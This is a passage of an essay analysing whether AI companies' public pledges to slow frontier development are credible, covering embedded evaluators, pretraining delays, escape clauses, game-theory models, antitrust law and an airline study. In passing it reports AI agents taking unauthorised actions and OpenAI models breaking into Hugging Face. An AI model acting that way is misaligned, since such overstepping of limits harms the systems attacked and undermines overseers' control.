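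Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

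Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. Under a provision he quotes from Apollo's agreement, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A refusal would reflect badly on OpenAI, so the company has a reason to confirm harmless findings. The initial assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so a rival would not necessarily learn from them whether OpenAI had kept a promise about its schedule.

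### The six-week delay

Anthropic had planned to start *pretraining* its next model in November 2026. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of data. On November 30 Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

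Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. But smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

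Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several of its most senior capability leads, to work on safety and security, and it has repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The staff moves make the delay more believable, because a company secretly racing would want its best researchers on the next model. Competitors might also hear about the moves from friends or job applicants.

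To verify the delay, a rival would need to know that Anthropic had really planned to start in November, that no large run began before January, and that the company did not use the time for equally valuable work. Outsiders can't establish any of these from the essay. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, raised the last point, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and need the time and computing power for the later stages of their training anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose so blatant a deception. That is plausible, but an employee might not notice if the company had modestly exaggerated how firm the November date was.

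Suppliers have some evidence of their own. SpaceX, which leases Anthropic a supercomputer and also owns a competing AI company, may be able to tell how heavily the machines are being used, but it could not easily tell from their power use whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions. METR could learn more by comparing Anthropic's dated plans with the company's training records. A short statement from METR confirming the delay would be more useful to a rival than any detail Amodei could add.

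Both companies announced their earlier pauses either during them or afterwards. OpenAI committed to two weeks without reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its own agents took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, and disclosed this only later. A pause cannot reassure rivals while it lasts if they don't know about it, but disclosing it afterwards can still affect their next decision by showing what the company is willing to give up. The November announcement could do both because the delay had at least a month left.

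The 14-day wait is easier to check and a much smaller sacrifice. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to make future models more capable. This is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI system helps build a better one. Amodei recommends that the law require more than 60 days. If a company finished such a model every six months, two weeks would take up about 8% of the cycle and 60 days about a third.

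Anthropic's internal records should show who used a model and for what, so evaluators with access to them could confirm that the company kept to the wait. The company accepts the drawbacks of waiting again with each new model, which gives rivals repeated evidence. But Amodei calls the wait an experiment that may grow longer. It could also end, so rivals should not plan on it lasting.

### Promises that depend on rivals

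Companies can also limit what they risk by adding escape clauses, as Anthropic did in its old policy. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. But OpenAI may lower these requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

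OpenAI's conditions require it to rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to support that claim.

Google DeepMind is less specific in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It argues that some safeguards do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and says its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on what the others do. It does not name a minimum it would keep to if the others did nothing.

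Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has had no such clause. But it only recommends the stricter safeguards for the whole industry, and in practice these depend on other companies or governments. Anthropic's willingness to consider a delay also depends on its rivals, because it applies while Anthropic leads the race. The November delay is consistent with that rule. Rivals should expect less restraint from Anthropic once one of them catches up.

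Each clause tells competitors how the company may react to them, and this can deter a rival from moving first. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 4 while both companies are careful and 5 while it rushes alone. If A had promised to be careful whatever happened, B would rush. Now suppose that A will respond by rushing too, after which each gets 2. If B rushes alone for a fraction *f* of the period, its average payoff is

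5*f* + 2(1 − *f*) = 2 + 3*f*,

which is less than 4 if *f* is below two-thirds. Over a year, A would have to respond within eight months. An escape clause can thus protect caution better than an unconditional promise, provided that rivals expect the company to use it quickly. The threat fails if a few months alone in front would give B a permanent lead.

OpenAI's conditions make a quick response less likely, because confirming a competitor's lapse and assessing the overall risk both take time. Google's "may" leaves a rival unsure whether Google would respond at all. Anthropic's rule does little to deter recklessness, because a rival's progress triggers it whether that rival is careful or reckless.

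The same clauses can spread one company's lapse to the rest. Suppose each of four companies has an independent 5% chance in a given year of cutting its safeguards on its own initiative. If the other three always respond by doing the same, the chance that all four cut them rises to about 19%. OpenAI's clause limits the damage by requiring the company to remain safer than the competitor, but that is a low standard if the competitor has almost no safeguards. Each company may also judge correctly that relaxing its own safeguards adds little risk, even though the combined effect is large.

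SB 53 does not prevent this, because a company that uses an escape clause in its published policy is still following that policy. A company can also start the process by mistake. For example, a competitor with a looser clause than OpenAI's could have treated the missing safety report for Grok 4 as a lapse and cut its own safeguards before xAI published the model card.

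## Offers to slow down if rivals do

A conditional pledge commits a company to more caution once its rivals are careful too, unlike an escape clause, which lets it relax its safeguards once a rival has done so. In the two-company stag hunt, a company that is always careful gets 0 if its rival rushes. A company that is careful only while its rival is, and can immediately see what its rival is doing, gets at least 2. If it needs a quarter of the period to notice that its rival has rushed, it gets 0 for that quarter and 2 afterwards, an average of 1.5.

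If both companies could make such pledges binding, each would in effect choose between a payoff of 4, when both are careful, and 2, when both rush. Neither could get 5 by rushing alone, so this would be true even in the prisoner's dilemma, where an ordinary promise fails.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, describes a way to reduce the risk further. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to charity if the other does, whoever pays first has to trust the other to follow. They can instead divide the money into many small payments and take turns. Each then risks little to test the other's good faith, and cheating early would end an exchange that both want to continue. Two AI companies could similarly slow down for a month at a time, so that neither would lose much more than a month by trusting the other. This works less well if a company believes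 that a month's lead could decide the race.

### What the condition leaves open

"We would slow down if everyone did" is still cheap talk. If a slowdown would cost a company $100 million and there is a 2% chance that every rival agrees, the pledge costs the company only $2 million on average. The more companies and countries the condition includes, the less likely the speaker will ever have to act.

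Two companies can also make the same pledge sincerely and both keep rushing, each waiting for the other to slow down first. Neither has broken its word, so customers, staff and investors have nothing to punish. A conditional pledge can create audience costs only after someone has settled which rivals count, what they must do and when, and who will check.

In its June 2026 pledge, Anthropic did not name the rivals or define a slowdown. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful slowdown would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". That probably includes Chinese developers, who had made no publicly known comparable offer.

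### A race with a shared disaster

Whether a company would want to keep such a pledge depends on how dangerous the race is. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A company's capability is the sum of its past progress.

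A *safety threshold* represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than a racing company advances. A disaster that would end both companies' profits is possible only when the more capable company is above the threshold, and the risk may rise with the distance. Pacing means advancing at the same speed as the threshold.

At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on how the risk compares with two cut-offs:

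- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

If the risk rises during a race, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant risk that would make racing equally profitable.

Suppose, for example, that α is 40% a year, β is 20% a year, and safety advances at half of full speed. The cut-offs are then 10% and 20% a year. Suppose also that two companies both start at the threshold and discount future profits at 30% a year, and that the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. The table gives the value of each path to these companies, in multiples of their current annual profit.

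| Risk of disaster above the threshold, per year | Both race | Both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Racing only |
| 15% | 4 | 5 | Racing and pacing |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5 | Pacing only |

If both companies race, their profits grow at 20% a year until a disaster, compared with 10% if both slow down. Racing together is therefore worth a disaster risk of up to 10% a year. When the risk is lower than that, no mutual promise to slow down can hold, because a company that breaks it and races alone does at least as well as if both had raced.

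Suppose one company is slightly ahead and its rival will race regardless. If the leader slows to the speed of safety work, it gives up 20 percentage points of annual growth, because its progress slows while its rival's does not. It will choose to do this only if the risk is above 20% a year. If the risk is between 10% and 20%, both companies would be better off slowing down together, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to race. If the two are exactly level, slowing down alone doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival's model is then the most advanced.

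Slowing down alone can hurt a company, though the loss may be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up and then races again earns about 1.5% less than one that races from the start.

In the middle region, companies can sustain pacing if each paces until either one races, and then races forever. This rule is much like a conditional pledge backed by a threat. It works only if pacing is at least as profitable as racing for both companies.

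Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a company gives up less growth. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed in the example, the cut-offs would fall to 5% and 10%. Waiting too long to slow down makes restraint harder. At a risk of 15% a year, two evenly matched companies already above the threshold would pause only if safety could catch up within about a year, because in a longer pause they would lose too much growth while remaining in danger.

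The pacing that Fudenberg and Koh study also puts most of the burden on the leader, which may pause and wait while the company behind races until it draws level. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, suggested something similar in a June post quoted by Willison (2026). He proposed that the company with the top-ranked model stop using it for frontier research but let everyone else have access. He criticised Anthropic for doing the opposite, though he did not himself want to slow AI's self-improvement. Anthropic's later 14-day wait before using a new model in frontier research is a much smaller step towards his proposal.

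A trailing company could sincerely support a slowdown and still race until it caught up, so its support is weaker evidence of restraint than the same words from the leading company.

### How a public call could change the outcome

Fudenberg and Koh's theorem does not predict which equilibrium companies will reach in the middle region, but a public statement might help them settle on slowing down. Schelling found that people who need to match each other's choices often choose an option that stands out, which he called a *focal point*. A prominent call for pacing could lead each company to expect the other to slow down, which would make slowing down worthwhile for both. Executives in the model make no public statements, so this is an inference from it, but Charness's experiment, in which a costless message greatly increased cooperation, gives it some support.

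Aumann's objection still applies. A rival's progress lowers a company's profit, so even a company that planned to race would want its rival to pace and would join the call. Outside the middle region, the call would do little good, because companies facing a low risk would race anyway and companies facing a high enough risk would have reason to slow down without it.

Executives may also disagree about the risk. If one company's leaders put it at 15% a year and another's at 5%, the second company will race even if it believes the first company's pledge. Evidence about the danger would then be more useful than another promise. Amodei tried to supply such evidence in September by arguing that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

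The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* compares OpenAI and Anthropic's position to a prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other would not take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough for both to slow down, the game is a stag hunt, or Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also rejects the prisoner's dilemma label.

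Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that choose between speed and safety only once, so none can slow down first and wait to see whether its rivals follow. If the market is larger than a critical size, the companies race even though building human-level AI has a negative expected value for them. Commitment devices can improve outcomes in some settings, which suggests that companies in this position need more than a public call to slow down.

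*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers two states instead of two companies and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. Fudenberg and Koh likewise think their results might apply to the United States and China. Their model assumes that both sides know where the safety threshold is and how fast it moves. AI companies have no agreed way to measure either, so two companies could sincerely promise to stay below the threshold and still disagree about whether one of them had crossed it.

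### Progress that rivals cannot see

Pacing is harder to sustain when a company can build a lead in secret. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model by assuming that each company sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival's AI model becomes public. A company keeps any lead it builds during the delay, even if its rival then starts to race.

The delay matters most when the risk is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. With the figures above and a risk of 11% a year, pacing can last if the delay is no more than about six months. At 15%, the limit is about three years. Below 10%, pacing fails even without a delay, and above 20% it can last whatever the delay. Anthropic took about four months to offer its first Mythos-class model to the public. A delay of that length could undermine an agreement, but only within a narrow range of risks.

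Fudenberg and Koh point out that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting progress before release. Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies the speed of monitoring in a race where a company that stops cannot start again.

The extension probably understates the danger of secrecy, because it assumes that a model can cause a disaster only after release. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. An agreement that limited only releases would not have prevented that attack.

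### From the pause letter to the July statement

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies. Musk signed the letter, but Nevada business records show that he had incorporated X.AI Corp. on March 9, about two weeks before the letter's date. He announced the company in July.

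The pause would have done little to hold xAI back, because it had no model close to GPT-4 and could have hired staff and bought chips while OpenAI waited. Musk had warned about AI for years and may well have meant what he signed, but OpenAI had no way to tell whether he was sincere or wanted time for his new company to catch up.

Altman said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Competitors could not check that statement either, and it did not depend on what they did.

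Amodei later wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of more capable ones. He thinks current models are much more useful for such research, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By his account, a pledge to slow down should also include a plan for using the time.

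At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Because so many parties would have to agree, rivals could learn little from the statement about what Google DeepMind would do next.

Anthropic's conditional pledge of June 4 was narrower. Axios describes the company as the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the same text that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic presented these figures as reasons for concern, but competitors could also learn from them how useful its models had become in its own research, so the pledge may have encouraged some rivals to speed up.

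In July, employees of several companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It does not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of slowing down later.

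Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, signed alongside the senior figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The number of signatures later reached 1,386. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. All this gave each company evidence that influential people at its rivals wanted to make a slowdown possible, though it did not bind any company. Those people would also be among the most likely to object if their employers refused a workable agreement.

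### The replies to Amodei's essay

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which combined Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with proposals that depended on others. He proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

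The heads of the other leading companies replied within a day. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis said "the direction is correct" but the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). Only Altman promised to act. The table lists separately what each of them endorsed, what he promised, and what his company then did.

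| Executive | What he endorsed | What he promised in September | What his company had done by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slower progress across the industry | Evaluators with access like an employee's | Admitted METR's team and delayed its next pretraining run |
| Altman | Pacing | Evaluators with similar access | Signed narrower agreements with four organisations and reported a training pause in September |
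| Musk | Amodei's essay | Nothing | No known change |
| Hassabis | The essay's general direction | Nothing | No known change |

Musk gave up nothing with his endorsement, and his company was trying to overtake Anthropic. Hassabis probably no longer sets DeepMind's timetable, so competitors could not take his approval as evidence of its plans.

OpenAI's pause is stronger evidence. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes the remark. Altman and Brockman named no outside organisation that could confirm the pause.

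The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Altman also said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing. The delay could reduce the pressure on the company to show fast growth, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to a slower training schedule. None of these acts fulfilled a conditional pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI each held something back, but neither is known to have done so because the other had.

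### OpenAI proposes a limit and Anthropic answers

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal on November 22. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted companies to use *perplexity* as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

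OpenAI measures this on private code that it keeps out of its training data. It reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. According to The Rupture Brief, under Pachocki's plan no company would cross a first limit until its methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

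On November 30, Altman and Brockman supported the idea of limits, proposing that companies agree on how far AI may surpass people and show that their safeguards are adequate before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

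That commitment is hard to test, because a company could always say it had not surrendered control. A numerical limit is easier to test, but only if companies measure the same thing. On December 4, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan published his company's loss figures and pointed out that each company uses its own code. A loss of 0.76 at OpenAI could therefore correspond to a different figure at Anthropic.

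Kaplan also argued that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Such a limit could miss capability gains from later training. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference came from training after pretraining, the stage that perplexity measures.

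Embedded evaluators might solve part of the problem. They could run the same secret test on every company's models, which would make the results comparable and keep companies from training on the questions. They would need to measure finished models as well as the results of pretraining. Kaplan's post mentions outside evaluators, but the two OpenAI essays do not.

This exchange went further than the replies in September because each company gave the other something specific to evaluate. Pachocki named a measure, and Kaplan published data and explained why the measure was inadequate. The companies had not agreed on a limit, a date or a way to check compliance, so neither had yet promised to slow down at a particular point. On December 7, MIT Technology Review published an interview in which Pachocki said, "We must establish a stopping point."

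### Who gains from pacing

Critics doubt that these offers are mainly about safety. After Anthropic's June pledge, David Sacks accused the company of racing ahead despite its own warnings and wrote, "you want the government to save us from... you". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and professor at New York University, said Anthropic did not want a pause and was using the idea as rhetoric before its stock market listing. Outlook Business quotes both. If Marcus is right, the pledge was meant for investors, and competitors should have ignored it.

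In the New York Times on December 5, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the broader argument that AI companies profit from public panics about their technology. Her essay centres on a sequence of events that Parekh (2026) describes in *AI: The 'AI Fear Arbitrage'*. On November 30, a rumour spread that unreleased AI research had broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption. Amodei called for more regulation that morning, OpenAI echoed him, and Anthropic's share price jumped. The company published the research only that evening, and the research had not broken RSA.

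It is hard to know what investors were responding to. They may have thought that regulation would help Anthropic, or that the rumour showed how advanced its models were. In September, when the calls for slower progress came without such a rumour, AI shares fell. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's listing is also hard to explain as an attempt to sell shares, although he could have had other reasons for it. A company can make the same pledge out of sincere concern or as marketing, so competitors learn more from what it gives up than from the pledge itself.

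Another objection is that pacing would protect the companies already in front. Fudenberg and Koh mention two critics, the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, in connection with the concern that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Amodei gives this argument some support when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a leading company has an obvious reason to want.

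Whether established companies gain from a slowdown depends on the rule. If every company may improve only at the same maximum speed, the leader stays ahead. A fixed ceiling on capability lets other companies catch up, because they can keep improving until they reach it. Expensive testing requirements favour large companies, unless they apply only to frontier models. A leader that accepts a ceiling therefore gives rivals better evidence of its intentions than one that asks for a common speed limit.

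### Antitrust law and public invitations

A conditional pledge is more believable when it specifies what rivals must do, but this detail also makes it look more like an invitation to collude. American antitrust law generally allows a company to slow down on its own. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A court needs evidence of an agreement to find a violation, so companies do not break this rule merely by responding to each other's public behaviour.

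However, courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, such as conduct that would make no commercial sense for a company acting alone. An executive who says "we would slow down only if our rivals did" provides evidence that slowing down alone would make no commercial sense for the company. If the company and its rivals then slow down, a lawyer could argue that they reached an agreement through their public exchange.

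The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two main American antitrust agencies, can challenge an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, one of two large American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts. The chief executive had said on a call with investors that Valassis would stop pursuing its rival's customers with low prices, but would return to its old strategy if the rival kept pursuing Valassis's customers. Valassis settled and accepted an order not to make such invitations again.

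The commission's 1998 case against Stone Container is closer to an AI pause because it involved cutting production. The commission said the company had temporarily shut down some of its cardboard mills and invited competitors, partly through public statements, to join it in raising prices. Stone Container also settled. Such settlement orders carry no fine in themselves, but an AI company would worry about private lawsuits if rivals had accepted its invitation.

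AI companies would say they want to prevent accidents, not raise prices. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court held that the engineers could not justify their rule by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. A joint promise to delay new models would face the same difficulty. A common testing standard is easier to defend, because companies can still compete to meet it sooner, and courts weigh the benefits of many such standards against the harm to competition.

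Companies have much more freedom when they address the government. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law does not prevent competitors from jointly asking for legislation, even if that legislation would restrict competition. The July statement fits well within this protection because its signatories asked for government help and made no agreement with each other. A direct public negotiation between OpenAI and Anthropic over where to stop is legally riskier.

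Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan, and Congress could pass an exemption. In September it was unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow coordinated pacing, as The Business Times noted. This uncertainty gives a cautious company a reason to keep its offer vague, but a company that never meant to slow down can also use it as an excuse.

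Some public evidence of the government's attitude to pacing comes from the companies. Altman told reporters in July that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow development as models become more capable. Axios reported that he thought this was "in everyone's interest", but he did not say the officials had agreed.

Nolan reported that the administration had delayed some releases through export controls and federal review, with few clear rules. Such a review can slow a company without any agreement between competitors, so it avoids the antitrust problem. But the company can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one.

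## Telling the effect of words from the effect of products

A company that speeds up or slows down after a rival speaks may be responding to something other than the statement. Executives tend to speak when they are selling a new model, raising money or responding to a scandal, and any of these can change a competitor's plans by itself. On the day Microsoft presented its new Bing, Satya Nadella talked about making Google dance, and Anthropic published test scores along with its warning about Mythos. The Navier–Stokes rumour is unusual because OpenAI acted on it before it could see a product or a proof, which is why Ding cites it as evidence that companies respond to news of a rival's progress.

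### Airline executives and "capacity discipline"

The American airline industry offers a much better chance to isolate the effect of talk. Listed companies hold *earnings calls*, public conference calls in which executives discuss the latest quarter with analysts and reporters. On these calls in the 2000s and 2010s, airline executives often praised "capacity discipline", which meant limiting the number of seats on sale. Passengers sued four airlines in 2015, alleging that the executives meant these remarks for each other.

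*Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry* (Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden, 2021) tested the allegation on 520 call transcripts from 11 airlines, covering 2002 to 2016. The three researchers marked every call in which an executive used the phrase. They also read 248 transcripts that software had flagged because "capacity" appeared together with "demand" or "GDP", and marked the 105 that all three judged to express the same idea. They counted doubtful cases as discipline, which made an effect harder to find. The older national airlines, such as American, Delta and United, raised the idea in 41% of their calls and Southwest in only 7%, so the study concentrates on the older airlines.

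Some of the statements resemble AI companies' conditional pledges. In 2008 Alaska Airlines said it would make some cuts and "see what happens competitively", and that it could reverse them if it lost ground.

The researchers then checked, for each month and each route between two airports, whether all the older airlines flying the route had talked about discipline on their latest calls. When there were at least two of these airlines and all of them had, each airline on the route offered 2.02% fewer seats on average over the following three months. For comparison, seats changed by an average of 3.67% on similar routes without such talk.

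The comparison works because the same calls can include every airline on one route but not on another. Suppose Delta and United talk about discipline and US Airways does not. A route that only Delta and United fly then counts as one where every airline has talked about it, but a route that all three fly does not. The researchers could compare Delta's routes with each other in the same quarter, which removes the influence of anything that affected all of them equally, such as higher fuel prices. They also controlled for each airline's usual number of seats on a route and for trends at each airport.

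Two innocent explanations remained. Executives might have been telling investors about cuts they had already planned, but then they should also have cut seats when their competitors said nothing, and on routes where they had no competitors. Or the airlines might have been sharing honest information about weak demand, but then an airline that had kept quiet should also have cut seats after hearing all the others. Neither pattern appears in the data.

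| Who talked about discipline | Change in seats |
|---|---|
| Every older airline on the route | −2.0% |
| Only the airline whose seats are counted | +1.7% |
| All but one of the older airlines | −0.2%, not significant |
| All except the airline whose seats are counted | −0.1%, not significant |
| The only airline on the route | +0.3%, not significant |

The researchers also repeated the analysis with six other words that executives used in similar contexts and about as often, including "slow", "weakness" and "stable". None of these words was associated with fewer seats, and the estimate for "discipline" barely changed.

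The result is uncertain. When Aryal and colleagues defined routes by city instead of by airport, the effect disappeared, and it returned only when they left out New York and Washington, which have three airports each. Airlines also offered about 0.7% more seats than expected on a route just before all the airlines on it had talked about discipline. The researchers treat this as reassuring, but it could mean that part of the later fall was a return to normal. They caution against reading the results as proof of collusion.

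Still, this is the best statistical evidence that executives' public words can accompany restraint among competitors, and the pattern appeared only when all the main competitors had spoken. The study draws on theoretical work showing that cheap talk can help firms cooperate when they cannot observe each other's actions well. Airlines see each other's list prices but not what passengers pay. Talk might help AI companies in the same way, because they see each other's releases but not each other's testing. But airlines compete on many routes and can change how many seats they offer within weeks if a competitor cheats, which makes restraint easier to maintain.

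### Why AI is harder to study

The airline study used 841,991 monthly records, each covering one airline's seats on one route. Airlines have to report this data to the government. There are only four or five leading AI companies, and no law requires them to report how many days they spent on testing.

Because there are few companies, there are also few events to study. Suppose a company releases a model every six weeks on average, with a standard deviation of three weeks, and a rival's boast shortens the wait for the next release by one week. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, a researcher would need about 140 releases that followed boasts and 140 that did not. At one release every six weeks, collecting them would take about 32 years.

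The AI industry also has no equivalent of a route that only one airline flies. Every leading AI company hears every boast, usually within minutes, so researchers have no unaffected companies to use for comparison and have to examine episodes one at a time, as historians do.

### Five steps for judging an episode

The airline study suggests what to look for in a single case:

1. Date the statement, and separate it from any product, funding or scandal that came with it. A response that began earlier cannot be an effect of the statement.
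2. Find the rival's earlier schedule, such as the date Altman had given for o3-mini before DeepSeek released R1.
3. Find out what the rival changed. It may have moved a launch date, hired people or dropped a project, and sometimes it changed nothing but its tone.
4. Separate faster work on capabilities from defensive measures. OpenAI widened its cybersecurity programme after the Mythos warning, but that gave more defenders access to its tools and need not have come at the expense of testing.
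5. Look for internal documents that give a reason. A memo written at the time is better evidence than an interview given later, when executives have had time to choose an explanation.

Passing the first four steps shows only that a statement could have caused a response. The fifth step can show that it probably did, but outsiders can rarely complete it without a leak or a lawsuit.

### Measures of safety effort

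A changed launch date is weak evidence about safety by itself. Three measures of how carefully a company worked are at least sometimes available.

| Measure | Where outsiders can find it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days of safety testing | Leaks, testers' accounts, occasionally company posts | Automated tests can do more in less time |
| Days between release and safety report | Publication dates | A prompt report can describe shallow tests |
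| Safeguards in place at launch | Safety reports, outside attempts to break them | A company may list safeguards that work badly |

The second is the easiest to collect. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, for example, lists the company's reports, so anyone can compare their dates with those of its launches. For the third, a list of safeguards is more useful than a company's own summary, such as the claim in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that the model came with its "strongest set" of safeguards.

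The best-known figures for the first measure come from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers sometimes had less than a week for a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one of them called this "reckless". Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests and fewer resources.

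Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) links the shorter testing to fears of a race, and competition is a likely cause. But testing time shrank over about two years, during which Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek all released competing models, and no particular statement by a rival stands out as the reason. The report is most useful as a baseline, because if testing already took only days in April 2025, a short test later that year would not show that a new boast had made OpenAI less careful.

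GPT-4o's one-week safety test in 2024 has a more specific link to a rival. Altman wanted to launch the model before Google's annual developer conference, according to Beebom, and OpenAI released it the day before. Later checks found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own limit for persuasiveness, and researchers worked on a fix after the launch. If this account is right, the date of Google's conference helped set a deadline for OpenAI's safety testers, although nobody at Google had boasted or taunted.

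### What executives wrote in private

The spring 2026 trial in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought out internal documents of a kind rarely made public, including emails, diary entries and text messages (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the exhibits one by one. A few show how people at one laboratory read another's public statements.

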